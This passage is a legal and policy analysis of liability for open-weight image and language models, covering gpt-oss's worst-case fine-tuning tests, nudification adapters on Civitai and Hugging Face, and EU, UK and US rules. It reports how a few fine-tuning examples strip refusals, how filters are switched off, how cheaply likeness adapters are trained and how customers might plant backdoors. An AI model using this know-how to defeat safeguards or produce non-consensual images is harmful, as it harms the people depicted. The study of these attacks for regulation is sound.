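Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as it could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled attacker who had good data and more than $1 million of computing time but could not have built such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero and left its other abilities intact. They then trained one version on biology, with a web browser and expert data, and another on 264 hacking exercises.

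OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) compares o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level, with two versions of an open-weight model, one trained on biology and the other on hacking. For biology, a model reaches the High level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. The two did about equally well on tests by SecureBio, an outside organisation. Training on hacking barely helped, and the model failed every exercise on a simulated network unless the researchers gave it hints. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that neither version reached the High level.

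The study specified the attacker's skill, budget and freedom to change the model, as a capability standard for open weights would require. It also suggests that refusal training should count for almost nothing as a safeguard against a well-funded attacker. OpenAI based its argument for release on what the model could not do even when it did not refuse. As of October 2025, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model that Casper and colleagues knew had undergone a published test of this kind before release.

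But OpenAI was testing its own product and wanted to release it. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and that better tools might have brought out more capability. The conclusion also depends on the methods available in 2025, and anyone who kept the weights can apply newer ones in 2027. A provider can withdraw a hosted model that fails a later test, but copies of gpt-oss would remain in circulation, so a later test could only show how much risk the public already faced.

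OpenAI had also removed hazardous biological material from the training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. It found no clear effect when it compared gpt-oss with a similar model trained without the same cuts. This is only weak evidence against *Deep Ignorance*, since a model can learn a subject from half of the available documents. A regulator that credits developers for filtering should therefore ask how much relevant material remained and test the filtered model.

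### Stable Diffusion 2 and its successors

The first versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of open image models, came out in 2022 with a separate filter for finished pictures, which users could turn off. Louk (2026) recounts in *Deepfakes, Real Enforcement Challenges* that the training data for version 1.5 included intimate images and images of child abuse.

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2 in November 2022, after filtering sexual content out of the pictures used to train it. According to the model's documentation, the filter discarded any picture that a classifier rated more than 10 per cent likely to be unsafe. This strict threshold also removed many ordinary pictures of people. Users complained that the new model drew bodies badly and no longer recognised many celebrities and artists' styles. The filter was only part of the cause, because Stability had also replaced the component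 that interprets the user's words.

Two weeks later Stability released version 2.1. It acknowledged that the filter had removed too many images of people and raised the threshold to 98 per cent for the last part of the training. Many users had meanwhile stayed with version 1.5, which Stability could not make them give up, and one group began raising money to train models on adult images.

A law that applies only to new releases has the same limitation. Users can keep an older model, so a safeguard required in new models protects fewer people than testing those models alone would suggest. The safeguard may still matter as older models fall behind in quality, particularly for video, where early models were much weaker.

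Developers of more recent image and video models have disclosed little about how they handle this. Casper and colleagues examined technical reports for six model families, including several that earlier researchers had linked to deepfakes. The reports for FLUX, from the German company Black Forest Labs, and Wan, from Alibaba, each devoted one to three sentences to removing unsafe training data. The reports for Stable Diffusion 1, Stable Video Diffusion, HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video did not mention it. None of the six described training against tampering or testing the model after hostile fine-tuning. Developers may have taken precautions that these reports omit. Black Forest Labs' model card for FLUX.1 Kontext, for instance, describes filtered training data, further training to suppress abusive images, and a licence that requires users to filter or review outputs. The licence gives the company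 grounds to sue a business that removes the filter, but it does little to stop an anonymous user from removing it.

### Applying the three laws

The laws of 2026 fall between two extremes. A capability standard that ignored safeguards would ban most capable open image models, because enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard. If the standard instead counted every safeguard present at release, a developer could comply by including a filter that users switch off the same day.

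If switching off a filter counts as a "significant technical modification" under the EU ban, a developer can argue that the system it released does not produce prohibited material without one. It makes more sense to judge a modification by the skill and work it takes than by the size of its effect. Switching off a filter has a large effect, since a system that blocked nudified pictures now produces them, but so does every successful removal of a safeguard. If effect were the test, all of them would be significant and the word would exclude nothing. Judged by skill and work, changing a setting is not significant, while collecting pictures and retraining the model probably is.

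The recital supports the same reading. It tells providers to consider foreseeable ways of getting around their safeguards "without significant technical modification", so the legislature evidently thought that users could defeat some safeguards without such modification. Under that reading, a developer that relies on a removable filter would have trouble showing that its safeguards "reliably prevent" prohibited material. It would have a better case if it had filtered the training data and tested the model with the filter off. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban are still a draft, so developers cannot yet rely on either reading.

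The European Union's allowance for open-source releases concerns only which corrections are reasonable after someone bypasses a safeguard, not which safeguards a provider needs before release. An open developer that learns of a bypass might publish a safer version, stop distributing the old one and warn the sites that host copies. It does not have to recall the copies, which is impossible, but that does not excuse releasing a model with poor safeguards.

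Open-source developers also cannot rely on the AI Act's general exemption for free and open-source systems, because it does not cover prohibited practices, according to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission publishes guidance on prohibited AI practices*. The ban covers AI systems, not models, so a developer that publishes only weights could argue, perhaps more successfully, that whoever adds the interface supplies the system. That argument is weaker if the developer also publishes a program that generates pictures from typed requests.

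If a British jury thought that a developer had supplied an open model for making fake intimate images, the developer would need section 99's defence of having taken all reasonable steps. A prosecutor might argue that keeping the weights private was one of those steps, so no open release could qualify. A court could avoid that result by asking what steps a careful developer of open models would take. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives the police guidance on the offence, but it is non-statutory and does not settle how a court should read the defence.

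A developer can stage the release. It first offers the model on its own service or to a limited group, watches how people misuse it, and improves the safeguards before publishing the weights. The developer gets some of the information that a hosting company has, although people who intend to fine-tune the model may wait for the weights.

Minnesota's law mentions downloads, so a developer that offers weights on its own website could face a penalty for each download that the law forbids. The law exempts tools that require technical skill, but the skill must go into controlling the output. An open model can be difficult to install, but that difficulty would not count if the user could then nudify a photograph with one click.

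### Openness and liability

Supporters of open weights argue that they also have benefits that hosted models cannot fully provide. Casper and colleagues list innovation, safety and security research, flexibility and wider access to AI. For example, outside researchers could study the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 closely because its developer had published the weights. Open weights also let small companies build products without depending on a larger competitor that could raise its prices or withdraw the model. Kapoor and colleagues, who devised the marginal-risk framework, add that people can run an open model on their own computers. A hospital can then analyse patients' records without sending them to an AI company. But this privacy also prevents the developer from noticing when a user makes abusive pictures.

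Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann propose, partly to protect open-source development, that liability fall on whoever removes a model's safeguards instead of on the original developer. This is fair when removing them takes real work, but less fair when the developer knew that anyone could do it in a minute.

Louk, a deputy city attorney in San Francisco writing in a personal capacity, argues that Stable Diffusion 1.5 made undressing apps possible on a large scale, and that developers should have to test models before release and build in protection against malicious fine-tuning. The evidence of misuse is strong. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child abuse. Another reason to regulate release is that a developer is easier to find than the many people who later modify its model.

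Louk concedes that people can get round existing protections against fine-tuning. The article also recommends a way for platforms to disable widely abused models. That could work for a model running on a platform's computers, but someone who has the weights can run them in a program without the off switch. Any requirement strong enough to guarantee control after release would in practice prohibit open weights.

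The dispute therefore depends partly on how well it works to pursue the people who turn a general model into an abusive product. San Francisco's city attorney sued sixteen undressing websites in August 2024. According to Louk, most are no longer accessible, and two agreed in settlements to close permanently. That is a substantial result for one lawsuit, though new sites are cheap to set up and their owners often hide abroad. Holding the original developer liable would reach a part of the supply chain that such lawsuits miss, but it would also affect hospitals, researchers and small companies that use the same model lawfully.

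### Sites that host model files

Most people download open models from sites that host them for many developers, such as Hugging Face and Civitai. These sites can make a model harder to get by taking it down, but they cannot delete copies that people already have.

Section 99 of the UK's Crime and Policing Act exempts sites that unknowingly store a generator and promptly remove it when they find out. The exemption applies only if the user who supplied the file was not acting under the site's authority or control, so a site that commissioned the model might lose the exemption. A site that runs the model for its visitors might also lose it, because the exemption covers only storing the file.

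The Act has separate exemptions for companies that only carry traffic and for those that keep temporary copies to speed up delivery. A company that keeps temporary copies must not modify the file, and must promptly delete its copy once it knows that the original has been removed or that a court has ordered its removal. Without the duty to delete, a banned model could remain available from these copies.

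The difficult question for a host is what it has to know. If someone reports a file called an undressing tool, with matching sample pictures, the host can easily identify it as a generator. If someone reports that a general image model can produce nudes, the host learns what the model can do, but not necessarily that it legally counts as a generator. If the host removed every such model after a complaint, it would in effect be banning models based on their capabilities.

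In the EU, the developer of a general-purpose model normally remains its provider even after uploading it to somebody else's site, according to the law firm Freshfields. A host does not take on all the developer's duties by storing the file, but it may have to act on notices under the Digital Services Act if distributing the model is illegal. In the United States, a host can argue under Section 230 that another person supplied the weights, which is a stronger argument than xAI has when Grok itself generates a picture.

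Finding bad models without waiting for reports is much harder than finding known illegal pictures. A host can recognise an exact copy of a banned file by its digital fingerprint, but even the smallest change to the weights produces a different fingerprint. Casper and colleagues estimate that tracing which models descend from others would take millions of comparisons on a site the size of Hugging Face. Testing each upload after fine-tuning would take even more resources. Names, descriptions, sample pictures and users' comments are easier to check, and they can also indicate what the uploader intended the file for.

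When one host bans a type of model, users may also move the files to another. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people. Louk recounts that users then uploaded to Hugging Face more than 5,000 models designed to make sexual images of people without their consent. The ban may still have made such models harder for casual users to find, but a duty on hosts works better if it applies to all the large ones and they tell one another what they have removed.

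## Fine-tuning and responsibility for modified models

The files that users moved between Civitai and Hugging Face in 2025 modify image models. Hobbyists, not the two platforms or the models' developers, made them by fine-tuning. Who should be responsible for the resulting pictures depends partly on what the fine-tuning did. It can add an ability the model lacked, for example when someone uses nude pictures to train a model that had none in its original training data. It can restore an ability the developer suppressed, usually by weakening the model's refusals. Or it can direct an existing ability at one person, as when someone trains an adapter on a woman's holiday photographs and loads it into a model that can already generate nudes.

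### Adapters that imitate real people

Most of the public evidence concerns fine-tuning a model to produce a particular subject, such as a real person. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) used Civitai's data interface to find 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". They checked the tag and found that it almost always meant a realistic imitation of an identifiable person. People had downloaded these models 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022.

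Four-fifths of the models were tagged as LoRAs, short for low-rank adaptation, the usual method of making an adapter. The method trains two thin grids of numbers for each layer it changes, and multiplying them together gives a correction for the whole layer. A layer of 3,000 by 3,000 has 9 million weights, while its two grids, 3,000 by 16 and 16 by 3,000, have 96,000 in total. A home computer can do the training because it involves only about 1 per cent as many weights.

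Hawkins and colleagues read the names and descriptions of 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux on Civitai and Hugging Face to find out whom they depicted. Just over 2,000 imitated real people, 96 per cent of whom were women. Of the hundred most downloaded "Celebrity" models, 97 depicted women, mostly actresses and musicians. But one woman depicted by a model had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. One user had uploaded 975 of the models, and about half of the 2,804 uploaders had posted only one.

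The study is better evidence of demand for likenesses than of demand for nudes. Only 0.2 per cent of the models were tagged "nude", though 14.5 per cent were tagged "sexy", and Civitai's ban on sexual pictures of real people gave uploaders a reason to avoid explicit tags. The researchers generated no pictures, for ethical reasons, so they could not measure what the adapters produced. Download counts don't show how many people used an adapter or how many pictures they made with it, and they exclude adapters that people never shared.

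Many uploaders said they used as few as 20 pictures of a person, and one tutorial advertised a training time of 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Hawkins and colleagues did not test these claims. Some of the most popular models used about 200 pictures, but most people with a social media account have posted enough photographs of themselves for someone to train a model of them.

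People who couldn't train an adapter could pay for one. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, studied 4,847 "bounties", public requests on Civitai with a reward attached, from October 2023 to January 2025. Most sought tools for steering a model towards content it had not learned to produce, so the market was largely for new abilities. The researchers classed 43 per cent of the bounties as adult, based on the site's own ratings of the example pictures, and confirmed that 323, or about 7 per cent, asked for imitations of real people. A bounty also adds to the chain of responsibility a person who requests and pays for the adapter but doesn't modify the weights.

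### What the hosting sites have changed

When Hawkins and colleagues did their count, Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people but allowed models that could make them, as long as the sample pictures were decent. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site banned all models of real people in May 2025, citing new laws and pressure from payment companies. Tensor.Art, a similar site, "temporarily" restricted celebrity models under the same pressure, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

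Civitai's ban led to the deletion of at least 50,000 models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is well above the count in *Deepfakes on Demand* and the 33,804 that *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) found in a separate survey of the site. But users had organised to save the files before they were deleted, and they gave the copies they moved to Hugging Face names such as "Test model" so that searches for a celebrity would not find them. Civitai had identified every file by its digital fingerprint, so Hugging Face could in principle have recognised exact copies under any name.

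Hugging Face at first removed only some of the models that Transformer sent it and did not ban the main uploaders, according to Transformer's July 2025 article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. The company's policy may have been part of the problem. Hawkins and colleagues thought that any model of a real person probably broke the rule against publishing content without the consent of the people represented, but 404 Media found nothing that explicitly forbade such models.

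A year later the concern had shifted to tools that need no adapter. Hugging Face lets users run small applications, called Spaces, on its computers. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the European non-profit AI Forensics gave an AI-generated picture of a woman to the models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces and asked each, in one plain sentence, to remove clothing. Seven of the nine complied. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests, according to Stan's *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (2026). Only 3 per cent of the Spaces that AI Forensics audited showed any sign of checking finished pictures.

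AI Forensics also monitored users' requests and classed 73 per cent of them as sexual. Of those, 83 per cent were to undress or otherwise sexualise someone. The percentages are probably higher than for Hugging Face as a whole, because people who want such pictures look for tools without filters. Bouchaud and Semenzin, who wrote the report, also note that an AI model did some of the classification. Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, reported that France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, had referred the findings to the European Commission, the police reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom.

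In August, AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically tests Spaces for this ability. A Space, unlike a stored model, already runs on the host's computers, so the host can send it a test picture as any visitor could. This makes it harder for a host to argue that it can only wait for reports, at least for applications it runs itself.

### How little training removes refusals

An early study of language models showed how easily users can restore behavior that a developer has suppressed. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama-2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI hosted and let customers fine-tune for a fee. They tested the models with 330 harmful requests, covering 11 kinds of use that the companies prohibited, and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness.

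Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, and it then complied with nearly any harmful instruction. Ten examples with no harmful content, written to teach the model to put obedience first, had much the same effect on both GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat. Fine-tuning on ordinary question-and-answer datasets, which developers use to make models more helpful, also weakened refusals, though less. The researchers suggest that the model may forget its earlier safety training, or that training it to be helpful may conflict with training it to refuse.

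Both models are long out of date, but experiments from 2025 support the finding. OpenAI trained away nearly all of gpt-oss's refusals, and in *Deep Ignorance*, training on harmless articles undid a safeguard. This evidence comes from text models, so the numbers of examples needed may differ for image models.

The finding that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals creates an awkward case for the law. Qi and colleagues imagine someone adapting a model into a tutor for high-school pupils without realising that the training has this effect. This person has weakened a safeguard without any bad purpose, and the original developer supplied a model that refused properly.

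### Rules for the person who modifies a model

Britain's two offences apply to anyone who makes or adapts a tool for a forbidden use, however little training it took. The careless maker of the school tutor is not liable, because they have not adapted anything for a forbidden use, and the developer of an original model is not liable merely because someone else found it easy to adapt. The text of section 72 published by the UK Government contains an exemption for hosts, similar to the one in section 99, that lasts until the host knows what it is storing.

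Adapters of real people are harder to classify. An adapter of a woman's face may be meant for portraits, so a court applying section 99 would have to look at how its maker presented it. Transformer found that most of the adapters it discussed were explicitly designed to work with pornographic image generators, judging by their file names or descriptions. That would be good evidence of purpose. If the adapter's page doesn't suggest pornographic use and the model it runs on was built to draw nudes of imaginary people, perhaps neither maker is liable, and responsibility falls on the user who combines them.

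The EU decides who must document a modified model largely by how much computing power the modification used. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10<sup>23</sup> operations, or a third of 10<sup>25</sup> for a model with systemic risk.

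One of the Commission's own examples shows how far an adapter falls below this. It describes an image model with a billion weights that took 200,000 hours of work by a graphics chip. The Commission assumes that the chip can do 300 trillion operations a second and runs at half that speed on average:

200,000 × 3,600 seconds × 300 trillion × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations

A third of the computing power used for the original training, the threshold for one modification, is about 3.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. If training an adapter takes 15 minutes on a chip of the same speed, the same formula gives about 1.4 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations, or one 800,000th of the original training. Its maker could train about 267,000 adapters one after another, which would take more than seven years, before reaching the threshold for one modification. The 15-minute figure comes from a tutorial for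 a different model, Flux, but the result is similar under the fallback threshold, because the adapter would use about one 250,000th of that amount.

Adding knowledge to a model can also take far less computation than the threshold. The Commission estimates that training a large language model takes six operations per weight for each word or word fragment of training text. Training a model with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion fragments, as in *Deep Ignorance*, therefore takes about 2.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. Fine-tuning a filtered model for 17 hours on two chips would take about 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, or 0.3 per cent of that, even with the fastest chips in the Commission's examples.

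The European Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold at present, and its *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". For most models, the new provider only has to document the modification, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the data it added. Requiring this of every hobbyist would produce a lot of paperwork and little safety. But the threshold is nearly useless for deciding who is responsible for prohibited material, because the most dangerous modifications can be among those that need the least compute.

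In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research service, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose looking at behaviour instead. A regulator could compare the modified model's abilities or answers with the original's. It could also use computing power and the amount of data as proxies that are easier to measure, once experiments had shown that they predict the change. The study sets no threshold. A regulator would need a targeted one here, since an adapter that teaches a model one woman's face leaves nearly all its other pictures unchanged, and an average over thousands of tasks could miss the change just as a count of operations does.

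### When the rules on systems apply

The one-third rule decides who has the duties of a model provider, whereas the EU's ban on nudification covers AI systems. Under the guidelines, a company that builds someone else's model into a system and puts it on the market may be the provider of that system, and so subject to the rules for systems. A company that loads an adapter into an open model and sells the result as an undressing app can therefore break the ban, even though it used almost no computing power. The supplier of the accidentally weakened school tutor may also risk breaking the ban if the tutor can make pictures and foreseeably produces prohibited ones, because the ban's test for general systems doesn't depend on intent.

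CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that other parts of the Act may also impose new duties when someone else modifies a system or uses it in a new field, for instance if the change moves the system into the high-risk category.

A hobbyist who uploads only an adapter may be covered by neither set of rules. Training the adapter takes far less than a third of the compute used to train the original model, and an adapter is arguably not a system. The Act's definition of making a model available also requires a commercial activity, though this includes free distribution by a business. Tips and bounties might make a prolific uploader's activity commercial, but a person who posts one file for free is probably outside the EU's rules for providers, though national criminal law could still apply.

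SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, also set a high threshold, but it would have left more responsibility with the original developer than the EU guidelines do. Fine-tuning one of the largest models would have produced a new model, with a new responsible developer, only if it used at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, the fine-tuned copy would have counted as a derivative, and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that it did not cause critical harm. This duty would have given victims a company to pursue, but it would also have made that company responsible for modifications made by strangers using data it never sees.

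### Companies that sell fine-tuning

A company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own computers sees the data. It can also test the resulting model and refuse to supply it, or supply it and filter requests and pictures afterwards. Under the guidelines, control over the weights may matter in deciding whether the original provider or the customer modified a model. A company that never hands over the weights therefore has a weak argument that it played no part in the modification.

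Besides inspecting the training data, the company needs to put harmful requests to the model before and after training and compare the answers. Inspection might catch ten harmful examples, but the ten obedience examples in Qi and colleagues' experiment contained nothing explicitly harmful, and the ordinary datasets were benign. Testing would be a small burden for most customers, and it would protect the honest ones from selling a product with weakened refusals. Qi and colleagues warn that a customer might plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. Such a model could pass every test that lacks the trigger, so the company would still need to monitor how customers use it.

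If a customer uploads 20 photographs of the same woman to fine-tune an image model, the company providing the service can ask for proof that she agreed. Hawkins and colleagues propose that hosting sites demand evidence of consent for models of real people, but a fine-tuning service is better placed to do this because it can ask before the adapter exists. Inspecting customers' data does reduce privacy, since a hospital may be sending patients' records, so the company should limit who sees the data.

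### When a modification counts as the original model's capability

The hardest question is how easy a modification must be before its result counts as something the original model could do. Effort is the obvious measure, and the EU adopted it when it told providers to expect people to get round safeguards "without significant technical modification". What each party contributed also matters.

| Modification | What the modifier supplied | What the original model supplied |
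|---|---|---|
| Ten examples that remove refusals | Willingness to answer | The harmful knowledge |
| Twenty photographs of one woman | Her likeness | The nude body, if the model can draw one |
| Nude pictures, for a model that has never seen any | The nude body | Faces, poses, lighting and skin |
| 24,453 documents on dangerous biology | Most of the specialist knowledge | Language and general science |

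We can check where a modified model's ability came from by imagining the same training applied to a model without that ability. Ten examples of obedience would not teach such a model any biology, so the dangerous answers came from the original model. Training on the woman's photographs would produce only clothed portraits, so the developer of a model that draws realistic nudes supplied an essential part of any nude picture of her. The developer could not have known whom a stranger would choose to depict, but it could have foreseen that someone would use the model this way.

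It seems fairer to attribute a modified model's prohibited output to the original model only when the modification was easy and the modifier supplied little of the prohibited content than to use either test alone. Nude pictures are easy to gather, so a test based only on effort would hold a developer responsible for nudity that someone else added, even if the developer had carefully kept it out of the training data. A developer who had suppressed dangerous knowledge in a model would still be responsible for it under a test based only on what the modifier supplied, even if experts needed a month to restore it.

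A statute could limit both the work and the training data involved, for example to one day's work with public tools and 100 training examples. Those limits would cover removing a model's refusals, as well as training a model that already draws nudes to depict a particular person. It is uncertain whether they would exclude a model trained without nudity. If a model can learn a face from 20 pictures, it might learn to draw a naked body from 100, so the legislature should have this tested before choosing the number.

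The effort needed to make a model produce prohibited output can also fall after release. Training an adapter takes some skill, but once a third party publishes one, others only have to load it. A developer's model could then count as "capable" of something because of a file the developer did not make and cannot delete. Judging the model by the tools that were public or clearly foreseeable on the day of release would avoid this, but people harmed with later tools could then bring claims only against the modifier, the host or the user.

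A user can target a particular woman with an image editor by uploading a single photograph, with no adapter or training. AI Forensics found that seven of the nine models it tested undressed an artificial subject on a plain request. If the original model can do this without modification, its developer cannot blame a modifier for the ability.
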